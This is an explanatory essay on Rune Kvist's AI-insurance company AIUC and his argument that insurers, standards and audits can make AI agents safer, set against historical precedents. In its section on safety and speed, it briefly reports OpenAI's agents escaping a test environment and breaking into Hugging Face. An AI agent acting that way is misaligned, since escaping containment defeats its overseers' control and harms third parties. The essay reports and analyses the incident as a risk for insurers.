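# Rune Kvist's case for governing AI through insurance, audits and standards

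## Rune Kvist, his company and the insurance terms needed to follow him

Rune Kvist is co-founder and chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, certifies those that pass and arranges insurance for them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using software or answering customers, to carry out tasks with limited human supervision. Kvist argues that whoever has to pay when an agent fails has a strong reason to find out how safe it is. He concludes that insurers can push AI companies towards safer products faster than legislation can, and more reliably than the companies' own voluntary promises can. In The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?*, a reprint of a July 2025 report by the business magazine Inc., he still leaves governments a key role in dealing with the largest dangers, such as AI-designed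 bioweapons.

### Kvist and his co-founders

Kvist earned a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, before he started AIUC. Accounts of his Anthropic job differ in how senior they make it sound. Inc. called him an early employee, while the author note under an opinion piece he co-wrote calls him a "former Anthropic product lead". Goldman's Fortune article *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025) gives the most precise description, saying he was the first product and go-to-market (sales) hire, in 2022. *What Will You Build For*, Cosmos Institute's interview with Kvist, has nearly the same wording, "first product/commercial hire". In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), a short conversation with his law firm, Orrick, Kvist said he joined a little before ChatGPT came out, which fits the 2022 date because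 OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. All of these descriptions probably go back to Kvist, and none comes from Anthropic.

He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, according to the author note in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist.

The Cosmos interview is the best guide to where Kvist's ideas come from. Asked for his influences, he named Benjamin Franklin, who started a fire insurance company in Philadelphia in 1752, and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices gather scattered knowledge and adapt to change faster than planners do. He added Florence Nightingale, who changed hospitals by making the causes of deaths visible. Among living thinkers he recommended Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance who proposes "regulatory markets", in which competing private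 bodies set standards and check compliance under government oversight. He also said that Moody's, the credit-rating agency, showed in 2008 "how private companies can fail at governance", so he was already aware of at least one serious objection to his own scheme.

Kvist has two co-founders. Rajiv Dattani was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he led work for insurers around the world, and then chief operating officer of METR, a research non-profit that evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before their release. He still serves on METR's board. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, held a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who want to start something instead of attending university, and had previously founded a consumer underwriting business. Dattani is the insurance specialist of the three. When an interviewer asked him and Kvist how the scheme works, Kvist gave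 the general idea and left the mechanics to Dattani. Dattani publicly made some of the arguments that readers associate with Kvist.

### The company from 2024 to 2026

Emergence, one of the company's investors, gives 2024 as the founding year in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, and Inc. put the official start in December. The founders worked out of public view until 23 July 2025, when they announced AIUC with a staff of five and $15 million of seed funding, the money outside investors put into a very young company.

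Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, led the round through his firm NFDG and supplied $10 million of it, according to Inc. Kvist told Goldman that Friedman had launched Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, while at GitHub and had watched customers hesitate because of the intellectual-property risks. Kvist said Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance start-up for a couple of years and, after a 90-minute pitch, said he wanted to invest.

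Two of the investors have ties to companies that build the most advanced models, which matters because the firm sells independent judgement of AI products. Ben Mann, who invested his own money, co-founded Anthropic. Friedman invested in June 2025 and then joined Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Other backers include the venture firms Emergence and Terrain, and former heads of information security at Google Cloud and MongoDB. Cosmos Ventures, which is connected with the Cosmos Institute, has also invested, as has Nathan Labenz, who disclosed his stake while introducing the founders in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

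In February 2026 AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, covering data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false model outputs stated as fact). TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) calls it the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. That is a marketing claim, and the digest is weak evidence for it because it is a loose summary of an interview with Kvist that misspells Friedman as "Freeman".

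The latest reported funding figure is unconfirmed. Neely (2026), an Australian technology adviser, writes in *AIUC $40m*, a post of 22 September, that the company "has raised $40 million". He names no investors and cites only a podcast interview with Kvist. His wording could equally mean a new round of $40 million or a total of $40 million, in which case the new money would be about $25 million. Neither AIUC nor any of its known investors appears to have announced the sum.

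### What AIUC sells, and who pays

Kvist told Orrick that the business provides a certificate and an insurance product that sit between the company that makes an agent and the company that wants to use it. AIUC tests the agent against AIUC-1, a standard it wrote and revises every quarter. According to the launch announcement carried by Insurance Journal (2025), the results affect both whether insurance is available and how much it costs, with safer systems getting better terms. Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC*, based on a launch-week interview with Kvist, adds that AIUC flags or turns away risky agents.

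The agent's maker usually buys the insurance. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* describes cover that AI companies take out to protect their business customers against losses of up to $50 million. Goldman gives two examples of what might lead to a claim, a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a financial assistant that misquotes tax information. A company that only uses an agent can also buy the insurance. Kvist gave Inc. the example of a retailer whose chatbot misinforms shoppers about its returns policy. In either case, other insurers back the cover. AIUC did not name them at launch, calling them only "the world's most trusted insurers".

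Even Kvist's own forecasts leave it unclear how large this business could become. Goldman reports that he predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent liability insurance by 2030, larger than cyber insurance. In the same week, Inc. applied the $500 billion to businesses' adoption of AI over the following five years, with insurance growing alongside it. At least one of the reporters must have misunderstood him, and Inc.'s version is much less startling. Konrad (2025), who profiled Kvist that week for the newsletter Upstarts Media, found that start-up founders had mixed reactions to the certificate. The field was still small more than a year later, when *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a September 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, called the handful of start-ups that insure AI risks "piddling in size relative to the task".

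### Where he has set out his case

Kvist has made the argument in a few places, usually with a co-author or a fellow guest:

- An essay of July 2025, with Dattani and Wang. Inc. quoted its opening worry, that a West which slows down alone could hand the century to China, while accidents will halt progress if it accelerates recklessly. The essay offers insurers as a way between the two.
- The opinion piece with Dattani and Cristian Trout, which appeared in Transformer, a publication about AI and politics. It is a short version of the historical argument. Trout, an AI policy researcher, was consulting for AIUC when he wrote it.
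- The Cosmos Institute interview, which Kvist gave alone and which covers his convictions more than his product.
- The episode of The Cognitive Revolution with Dattani, dated 30 November 2025. It runs for 73 minutes and goes furthest into how the insurance, the standard and the tests work.
- An interview with the technology publication Latent Space in September 2026, under the title "Underwriting Superintelligence: Backing Agents you can Sue". In Neely's summary its premise is that trust, and no longer capability, holds back the use of AI, and that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. A loss of that size would be four times the highest limit that AIUC advertised at its launch.

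Most of the interviewers had an interest in the company's success. Labenz is an investor, and the Cosmos Institute introduced Kvist as a founder backed by Cosmos Ventures. Orrick had just taken AIUC on as a client, and John Bautista, the partner who asked the questions, had helped create AIUC-1. The interviews are a good source for Kvist's views, but they are weak evidence that the product works, because the interviewers had little reason to press him on it.

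In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues for a mutual insurer, one owned by its policyholders, for the companies that build the most advanced models. Dattani wrote this proposal alone, without Kvist.

### The terms, by way of car insurance

Kvist and Dattani both explain their scheme by comparing it with car insurance, and the same example will do for the vocabulary.

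Suppose that 1,000 drivers each pay an insurer a yearly fee, or premium, of $600, for a total of $600,000. If 30 drivers crash and each crash costs $15,000, the insurer pays out $450,000 and has $150,000 left for staff, reserves and profit. If 50 crash, it pays out $750,000 and loses $150,000. The insurer needs to be able to predict roughly how many drivers will crash, and the crashes need to be mostly independent of one another. The second condition is central to the doubts Artzt and deVadoss raise in *Agentic AI and the law* about insuring against attacks by AI agents, because one agent can simultaneously attack thousands of targets that share a weakness.

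Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. A car insurer's underwriter considers the driver's age, driving record and model of car. If an insurer charges everyone the same, reckless drivers find the policy a bargain and careful ones leave, until the pool consists mainly of drivers likely to crash. Insurers call this adverse selection. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, gives the example of cyber insurers, whose underwriters assess a new client's security at length before accepting the client. AIUC's tests are meant to give underwriters the kind of information about an AI agent that a driving record gives them about a driver. In Fortune, Kvist drew a comparison with the better rate that drivers get for airbags and anti-lock brakes.

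Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. A driver with full cover, for example, may stop bothering to lock the car. Insurers can respond by making the driver pay the first few hundred dollars of each loss. LawAI lists stronger tools: insurers can make safety standards a condition of cover, reward safer practice with a lower premium, audit or monitor the policyholder, and refuse a claim. Kvist's case rests on these tools, because without them insuring AI agents might make their developers more careless.

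An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from a policy, as when a private motorist's policy doesn't cover racing. General liability insurance pays when a business harms somebody else. According to Artzt and deVadoss, the general-liability form used across most of the United States has allowed insurers to exclude losses from generative AI since 1 January 2026, and most large insurers have adopted that wording or something broader. If a policy doesn't mention AI at all, the insurer may owe money for AI losses that it never priced. This is called silent cover, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report, finds that it currently makes up most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. A company that uses agents may therefore have no cover for the losses they cause, or may have cover without knowing it.

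Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy against their own large losses. A hailstorm that dents 10,000 cars could ruin a local car insurer, so it pays a reinsurer to cover losses above some amount. A managing general agent is a firm that designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of insurers, which bear the losses. For example, a firm specializing in vintage cars might know what the cars are worth and how their owners drive, while a large insurer supplies the money for claims. AIUC's arrangement, as its founders describe it, is much like this. If an AI agent that AIUC has certified causes a $20 million loss, AIUC's insurance partners would pay most or all of it.

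The remaining two terms come from software. Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. The nearest equivalent for cars is the crash test. AIUC's testers try to get an agent to leak data, invent facts or act dangerously before a customer or an attacker does. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that AI insurers can use the results in their pricing models in place of the years of accident records that car insurers have.

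SOC 2 is a widely used auditors' report on how a software supplier protects its customers' data. A bank buying software can ask for the report instead of inspecting the supplier, and a young supplier without a reputation can use it to satisfy the bank's security department. Kvist wants the AIUC-1 certificate to serve the same purpose for AI agents. His scheme also adds an insurer who promises to pay if data leaks, which an auditor does not do by signing a SOC 2 report.

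## How insurance, standards and audits are meant to make AI safer

Kvist, Dattani and Wang published their essay "Underwriting Superintelligence" on 15 July 2025, eight days before they announced the company that sells what the essay recommends. Kvist has repeated most of the argument in interviews since. It comes down to six premises:

1. A serious AI accident would halt AI progress.
2. AI companies currently escape much of the cost of cutting corners on safety, because that cost falls on other people.
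3. Buyers can't judge for themselves how safe an AI product is.
4. An insurer loses money if it prices a risk too low, because claims then exceed premiums. It also loses money if it prices the risk too high, because customers then go elsewhere.
5. Insurers therefore demand standards, which spell out good practice, and audits, which check whether companies follow them.
6. Companies that pass the audits sell more, which gives them a reason to become safer.

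Kvist and his co-authors conclude that insurance can both make AI safer and speed up its adoption. They use the term "incentive flywheel" for the cycle in which insurance, standards and audits each strengthen the others.

### Once round the flywheel

Dattani explained on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution how insurance, standards and audits are meant to work. To illustrate his account, suppose a start-up wants to sell a bank an AI agent that answers customers' questions.

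The standard gives the auditor something definite to look for, such as a filter that checks the agent's answers against the bank's own documents. The auditor finds out whether the filter exists and works, so the insurer needn't take the start-up's word for it. The insurer bases its price on this evidence and charges a start-up with a good filter less than one without. The lower price, together with a certificate to show the bank, gives the start-up a reason to install the filter. If the bank signs, the start-up can pay its premiums from the revenue, and the insurer can spend part of the premiums on research, better standards and more rigorous auditors. The insurer also learns from any claims what the standard missed.

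Dattani thinks the scheme needs all three parts. An insurer needs a standard to tell good risks from bad ones, and without an audit a company can simply declare that it meets the standard. Insurance supplies the money, and the insurer loses some of it when the standard and the audit fail.

AIUC's own flywheel doesn't yet work quite like this. Venture investors funded its start, and Kvist said the companies developing AI systems pay a yearly fee for certification. Insurers paying for safety research is still a prediction, based on precedents in other industries, such as Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance. Dattani thinks almost every valuable use of AI needs an outside tester, but that low-risk products, such as tools for writing marketing copy, may not need insurance. For those products, the certificate has to work much like a SOC 2 report, with no insurer behind it.

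### Whether safety and speed go together

Kvist uses nuclear power as his example of how accidents can halt progress. Its promise, he told the Cosmos Institute, "died for a generation after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl", and he expects courts and voters to shut down AI progress too if AI causes major harm. A commenter on the interview found this expectation strange, since the US government was doing what it could to weaken AI legislation.

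Events since then partly support Kvist. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, a 2026 newsletter essay on AI policy, Dean Ball wrote that he had long feared policymakers would panic once AI's dangers became visible. By his account, a new capability changed the mood in Washington. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking skills, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, now seemed to want developers to release such models in stages, which would mean a delay but far less than a lost generation.

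An actual failure followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. AI development continued after that too. Kvist could reply, and it seems right, that Hugging Face contained the breach and that a deadlier accident would have had a different effect. The premise is plausible for a catastrophe but too strong for accidents in general.

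AIUC has since estimated that an AI catastrophe could do around $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The company expects the wider losses to run into trillions of dollars if insurers withdraw cover, businesses lose interest in AI and investors leave.

Even if the estimates are right, they give the industry as a whole a much stronger reason to be careful than they give any one company. A start-up that skips a $60,000 safeguard saves $60,000, but it shares the public backlash with all its competitors. Fear of a shutdown therefore isn't enough on its own, and the argument also needs a reason that applies to each company separately.

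Kvist argues that safety and speed support each other. He told The Cognitive Revolution that racing drivers wear helmets and seatbelts so that they can go faster round corners. His other example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, developed the technique, and Kvist credits it with making ChatGPT easier to steer and therefore more useful.

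In both examples, the person who wants the speed also gets the protection. A seat belt protects the driver, but not a spectator if the car leaves the track. ChatGPT's users wanted a model that did what they asked, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to use the technique whether or not anyone insured the result.

Ordinary seatbelts are a less encouraging precedent. They made driving safer, but Fortune (2025) recounts that only about 14% of Americans used them in the 1980s, that a majority opposed laws requiring them, and that carmakers were slow to promote them for fear of suggesting that their cars were unsafe. Use rose above 90% as evidence accumulated and authorities enforced the laws.

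Safety and speed conflict most plainly when a safeguard removes part of what the customer is paying for. If an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and its maker requires a person to approve each one, the agent becomes safer but much less useful. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, written for insurers after the Hugging Face attack, reports that they are beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human supervision from AI that runs with little or none. Insurers may therefore charge more to cover the independence that makes an agent worth buying. Kvist's claim doesn't hold for every safeguard, but it does hold for those that customers would want anyway, and there are probably many of these because careless products are common.

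### Promises that nobody checks

Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, said that many AI applications of the preceding two years began as weekend projects and were sold with no protections. A bank's purchasing department would struggle to tell these from careful products. Kvist said that large customers ask developers many questions and sometimes give up on buying because they aren't confident enough. Developers can publish descriptions of their security, but Kvist said that in doing so "they've graded their own homework".

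The founders also use this argument against relying on voluntary commitments. Dattani described a debate stuck between people who would let AI developers proceed under voluntary commitments and people who want strict regulation immediately. A company that makes a voluntary commitment usually chooses the terms, judges for itself whether it has met them, and owes nobody money if it hasn't. Dattani answers that an insurer doesn't want its clients to be able to break their commitments, because the insurer would have to pay.

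Buying insurance is usually voluntary, so a developer that finds its insurer too demanding can cancel the policy unless its customers or the law require one. The reader who doubted Kvist's nuclear comparison also disputed his claim that banks and hospitals won't deploy agents at scale without trustworthy assurance and insurance. The reader wrote that they already deploy AI at scale and leave technical teams to repair the damage afterwards. The reader also expected companies that are racing to capture a market, and have little to lose, to take no interest in insurance. If so, voluntary insurance is least likely to cover the companies that most need an insurer to restrain them.

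### What insurers do when they can't price a risk

According to Dattani, insurers want their clients to grow because premiums grow with them, so they don't want to impose pointless requirements. But they also pay for failures, so they don't want the requirements to be too lax. LawAI adds that, to avoid adverse selection, an insurer has to consider a client's culture and how it manages risk, as well as its technology.

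There are signs of the behaviour the founders predict. Mondaq advises insurers to ask, before issuing or renewing a policy, whether a named person answers for each autonomous system, what stops agents from reaching data they don't need, and whether employees use AI tools without permission. Companies with poor answers may face higher premiums or lose cover. But this advice doesn't show how many insurers follow it.

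To price a risk, insurers need data on how often losses happen and how large they are, and those data are missing for AI. An insurer that can't price a risk can stop covering it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers doing this by writing AI exclusions into their policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to write a standard for it or to pay an auditor.

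Many other insurers haven't yet decided whether to cover AI. PYMNTS reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI sits in silent cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude it explicitly. Insurers that haven't priced AI risk can't charge less for good safeguards. Some people in the industry told the Financial Times that such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies, which AIUC does sell. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, most insurers are not yet pricing AI risk as the flywheel requires.

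Kvist and his co-authors have conceded much of this. Trout and colleagues wrote that "sophisticated risk modeling for frontier AI systems" is missing, and that insurers who can't model a technology's risks can't effectively encourage good behaviour. They presented AIUC as one of a handful of organisations trying to fill the gap. A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, made the same point more harshly in a thread that the website frontpage reproduces. The reader compared the essay's phrase about insurers who "accurately assess risk through technical testing" to the joke drawing lesson that goes from two circles straight to a finished owl.

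Insurers' interests also differ from the public's. An insurer profits from paying fewer claims, which it can achieve by making its clients safer or by writing narrower policies and contesting more claims. Competition for customers limits the second method but doesn't remove the incentive to use it.

### Microsoft's copyright guarantee

The founders believe that certified companies will sell more, and some testimony supports them. Labenz asked Andrew Lee, whose agent product Tasklet was sponsoring the episode, whether he would like to buy insurance. Lee said yes, if only to show the policy to large customers. In AIUC's press release about the voice-agent policy, *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the ElevenLabs co-founder Mati Staniszewski calls certification "another step" towards deploying at scale. By then ElevenLabs already had annual recurring revenue of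 more than $330 million, so its later growth would be weak evidence that the certificate increased sales. A convincing test would compare the sales of similar companies with and without one.

Kvist's best evidence comes from copyright. In 2023, businesses that used AI to write text or code worried about being sued if the output infringed someone's copyright. According to Trout and colleagues, Microsoft responded late that year with its Copilot Copyright Commitment, "effectively insuring customers" against copyright violations by its AI tools. They say that within months companies from OpenAI to Adobe were offering similar protection, and suppliers needed a guarantee to compete. They think these guarantees spread because they made the decision to buy easier and showed customers that the supplier trusted its own product.

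Microsoft's guarantee was also a voluntary commitment, but it was a promise to pay, whereas most safety commitments are promises to behave well. A customer can enforce a contractual promise to pay without knowing how the model works.

The episode supports the claim that competition can spread financial guarantees quickly and without legislation, but it gives less support to the rest of the flywheel. A company of Microsoft's size can back such a promise with its own money, with no outside insurer, common standard or independent audit. The spread of the guarantees also doesn't show that the tools infringed copyright less often afterwards. And the conditions were unusually favourable, because copyright owners could already sue and Microsoft's customers knew they were the likely targets.

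Insurance is used when a supplier is too small for its own guarantee to be worth much. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that developers sometimes back financial guarantees with their own money. He considers this "a great way to do it", except that the developer may not have enough to pay. Trout and colleagues report that smaller AI suppliers have bought insurance so they can make comparable promises, and that they must install the safeguards their insurers require to get coverage.

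Kvist expects demand for such promises to grow as AI moves from answering questions to doing work. Makers of general chatbots make few specific promises, but the maker of a customer-service agent may promise to resolve a stated share of a company's enquiries. He told Orrick that once an AI company offers to do the work, "there's a question of who's going to take the responsibility."

### Who pays for the harm

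Companies bear some of the cost of cutting corners, and how much depends on whom they hurt. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and PYMNTS reports that a solar company, Wolf River Electric, is suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly defamatory statements in its AI search summaries.

Insurance coverage is less clear when an agent harms a stranger. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, uses the Hugging Face attack as its example. The victim of such an attack may be able to claim on its own cyber policy, since typical policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. But the professional errors policy of the company that operated the agent generally pays only if someone alleges that the company did something wrong, which is hard to establish when an agent has acted on its own.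 The victim's insurer could therefore pay for a failure by a company whose safeguards it never inspected.

This is a problem for the whole scheme, because liability insurance covers only what the policyholder owes. If AI companies don't have to pay for much of the harm they cause, their insurers don't either.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a firm's agent causes $200,000 of expected harm a year, meaning the average over good years and bad. A safeguard costing $60,000 a year would cut the expected harm to $80,000. It prevents $120,000 of harm for $60,000, so it is clearly worth having. Whether the firm buys it depends on how much of the harm the firm must pay for. (The figures leave out the insurer's expenses and profit.)

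| The firm's position | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it, including the $60,000 | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for all the harm, no insurance | $200,000 | $140,000 | Yes |
| Liable for a quarter, no insurance | $50,000 | $80,000 | No |
| Liable for a quarter, fully insured | $50,000 | $80,000 | No |

A firm liable for all of the harm buys the safeguard because it saves $120,000 in expected payments, while a firm liable for a quarter would save only $30,000 and does not buy it. Insurance doesn't change the second firm's decision. Its insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year without the safeguard and $20,000 with it, so the insurer can lower the premium by at most $30,000. A firm would have to be liable for more than half of the harm for the safeguard to save it more than it costs.

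Insurance therefore transfers liability but does not create it. In this example, other people bear $150,000 of expected harm a year both before and after the firm buys its policy. That harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who caused it. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that insurance lets companies "internalize those externalities", but the policy in this example does not.

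Readers on Hacker News raised this objection when the essay appeared. The user xmprt said that the scheme works only if the insured companies face the consequences when things go wrong, and that development will otherwise go unchecked. Another user, Animats, said that it would take large class actions, in which many victims sue together. Suppose the $200,000 of harm consists of $2 overcharges to 100,000 people. Nobody would sue over $2, so without a class action the firm would pay nothing even though it is legally liable.

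The user who posted the essay, brdd, agreed on behalf of its authors and said that insurers can insist on good practice, clarify who is liable, and cover most of the risk while leaving the developer to pay a portion.

Leaving the developer with a portion of the loss is a sensible remedy for moral hazard, but it doesn't address the missing liability, because it only divides the firm's quarter of the harm between the firm and its insurer. An insurer can specify what its own policy covers, but courts and legislators decide what a company owes to third parties. The founders seem to accept this. Trout and colleagues ask policymakers to assign liability more clearly, and Dattani said that the companies creating a risk should have to own it.

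Microsoft's guarantee suggests a better answer, which is that a contract can create liability where the law leaves a gap. If the bank in the earlier example won't buy the start-up's agent unless the start-up agrees to pay for three quarters of any harm, the safeguard saves the start-up $90,000 in expected payments, more than the $60,000 it costs. The incentive comes from the guarantee, and insurance makes the guarantee believable.

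### What insurance can still add

Insurance creates no liability, but it can still help by giving companies better information, ensuring there is money to pay for the harm, and helping customers insist on safeguards.

A firm that is liable for all $200,000 of harm may still skip a safeguard if it believes the harm would be only $20,000. An insurer that has seen failures at many firms can correct this mistake by quoting a premium that reflects the higher risk. Kvist points out that somebody always judges the risk, even without insurance, since a hospital that deploys an AI system has implicitly decided that the danger is acceptable. He thinks specialists would make that judgement better than non-experts at thousands of organisations.

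Testing can supply information directly. Kvist said that AIUC's first round of tests sometimes finds that up to 25% of certain attacks on a product succeed, and that this rate often drops by 90% after the developer makes repairs, which would cut a 25% success rate to 2.5%. The claim is plausible, since developers can usually fix a fault once they know about it. But the figures are the company's own, "up to" and "often" make them hard to check, and a lower failure rate in tests doesn't necessarily mean less harm to customers.

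Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes matters most when the company is small. Suppose that the $200,000 of expected harm comes from a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million disaster, and that the safeguard cuts the chance to 0.4%. A start-up with $1 million in assets can lose only that $1 million, however much it legally owes. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year without the safeguard and $4,000 with it, so it has no financial reason to spend $60,000 on the safeguard. If it held a policy covering the full $20 million, the safeguard would cut its premium from about $200,000 to about $80,000, and the start-up would buy it.

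In this case insurance does make the company bear a cost it would otherwise escape. But the start-up would never buy such a policy unless someone required it, because even the cheaper premium is many times the $10,000 it stands to lose. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that the law should require it, while Kvist relies mainly on customers to do so.

Customers can make a safeguard worth buying even when the law stays the same. For the firm liable for a quarter of the harm, the safeguard costs $30,000 more than it saves. If a certificate that requires the safeguard wins the firm one contract with a profit of $50,000, buying the safeguard becomes worthwhile. This part of the flywheel requires only a customer who cares about safety and has good reason to believe the certificate. It can work soonest because it doesn't require new law or a long record of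 losses.

But buyers mostly care about their own losses. A bank will ask whether an agent leaks the bank's data, and has much less reason to ask whether criminals could use the same product to attack somebody else. Kvist acknowledged this when he described the hardest arguments over what AIUC-1 should contain. He said that whether a product makes large cyberattacks easier may not be a priority for any particular customer, and that testing for it "might seem a little bit overkill". AIUC included some of these checks anyway because it judged that they would serve the industry as a whole.

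## What history shows about insurers and safety

Kvist and his co-authors base much of their confidence in insurers on three American precedents: fire insurance in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, the testing of electrical goods from the 1890s, and the car industry's crash ratings. Insurers improved safety in all three cases, but less than Kvist suggests and with a good deal of help from the law. Cyber insurance, the closest modern case, has a much weaker record, and the opinion piece in Transformer leaves it out.

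### Fire insurance in Philadelphia

In Trout and colleagues' version, Philadelphia's tightly packed wooden houses kept burning down, so Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in 1752. The mutual encouraged brick construction, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment. Trout and colleagues conclude that Franklin solved the city's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives".

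The company, the Philadelphia Contributionship, certainly tried to make houses safer. *Surveying the Present*, an essay in the company's digital archives, explains how. Before insuring a house, the directors sent a master carpenter to measure it and record details such as the thickness of its party walls (the walls it shared with its neighbours). The lowest rates went to brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a door onto a railed roof, from which people could fight a chimney fire. Owners of wooden houses with plastered wooden partitions paid the most, until the company stopped insuring wooden buildings in 1769. From 1768 the clerk wouldn't order a survey of a house outside the city until the owner had installed the rails and a trap door. So the company had a standard, an inspection and a price that depended on the result, which is very close to what Kvist proposes.

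The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* describes an earlier mutual insurer in Charleston, which a single fire overwhelmed in 1740, five years after it opened. Franklin had also founded a volunteer fire brigade in Philadelphia in 1736, sixteen years before the Contributionship.

The contrast between regulation and incentives is also mistaken. According to *The Philadelphia Contributionship*, a short history of the company, it turned down houses that broke existing legal specifications. One applicant, Lydia Biddle, couldn't get cover because of an unlawful wooden bakehouse next to her home. The insurer was partly enforcing existing law, and it wanted more. Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline* records that in 1795 it joined other insurers in petitioning the city to ban wooden buildings in the most crowded districts. By then it had refused to insure wooden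 buildings for 26 years, which evidently hadn't got rid of them. Owners without a policy could still build in wood and put their neighbours at risk.

Competition weakened the company's rules too. In the early 1780s it stopped insuring houses with trees in front, because trees could feed a fire and get in the way of firefighting equipment. Some owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival in 1784, the Mutual Assurance Company, which accepted trees and soon got the nickname "the Green Tree". The Contributionship dropped its own ban in 1810. The ban may have been excessive, but the owners would have responded the same way even if it had been essential.

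None of these histories compares the number of fires before and after 1752, so they don't show how much the insurer reduced them. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia says that the refusal to insure wooden houses encouraged building in brick, and that the company gave money for chimney sweeping and fire equipment. It also credits a more reliable water supply. Large fires continued, and one destroyed 354 buildings in 1850. The Contributionship probably made the houses it insured safer and encouraged builders to use brick, but "solved" overstates its effect.

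### Electrical goods

The founders' account of Underwriters Laboratories needs less correction. Electricity brought new fire hazards, and fire insurers funded a laboratory to research them, write standards and certify products. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, started it in Chicago in 1894, a year after the city's World's Fair showed electric lighting to millions of visitors.

The arrangement had three advantages. Ordinary fire policies already covered electrical fires, so insurers could gain from safer wiring without having to sell separate electrical insurance. Insurers also shared the cost of the laboratory, so none had to pay alone for research that its rivals would use for free. Finally, the products were uniform, so if a lamp cord passed the test, the next 10,000 from the same factory would be nearly identical.

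It is hard to say how many fires the laboratory prevented, because electricity was spreading and cities were adopting wiring rules at the same time. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the leading academic case for insurers as regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they say that the insurance industry developed many fire-prevention standards and building fire codes, which builders, firefighters, courts and lawmakers later accepted as the state of the art. Insurers supplied the expertise, and public authorities required people to use it. AIUC-1 resembles this precedent more than it does the other two, because it is also a technical standard used to test products.

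### Road deaths and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

Insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. The founders' July 2025 essay tells of an 80% fall in deaths per mile driven, while Trout and colleagues give 90% over the twentieth century and say that the Institute's crash ratings and its lobbying for airbags contributed. Both numbers are roughly right, but they cover different periods. Federal statistics give these rates:

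| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 to 1960 | 24.1 to 5.1 | 79% |
| 1960 to 2000 | 5.1 to 1.5 | 70% |
| 1921 to 2000 | 24.1 to 1.5 | 94% |

The rate was about 1.1 in 2019, so it had fallen by close to the essay's 80% since 1960. The 90% figure is weak evidence of the Institute's effect, because most of that fall happened before the Institute existed.

Its crash ratings also came long after its founding. For its first ten years the Institute mainly supported other organisations' road-safety work. It became a research body in 1969 under William Haddon, who had just finished running the federal government's new road-safety agency. It opened its own crash-test centre in 1992 and began its frontal crashworthiness ratings in 1995, when the death rate had already dropped to about 1.7. Ben-Shahar and Logue say in the Cato Institute article that the insurers' ratings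 came long before the government's, but this is wrong as far as crash tests go, because the government had been publishing crash-test results since the late 1970s.

Other changes also made driving safer in those decades. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and federal rules soon required seat belts in new cars. Motorways replaced more dangerous roads, emergency medicine improved, and states tightened their drink-driving laws. The federal road-safety agency has estimated that vehicle safety features saved around 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. State laws did much to increase seat-belt use.

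The insurers' clearest achievement was political. They lobbied for airbags for years, and when the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring automatic protection in new cars, the insurer State Farm sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1983. Airbags later became compulsory. The ratings probably helped too, since they let buyers compare cars and embarrassed manufacturers whose cars did badly. But State Farm sued to restore a regulation, so its case is a poor precedent for doing without regulation.

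### The cyber insurance experiment

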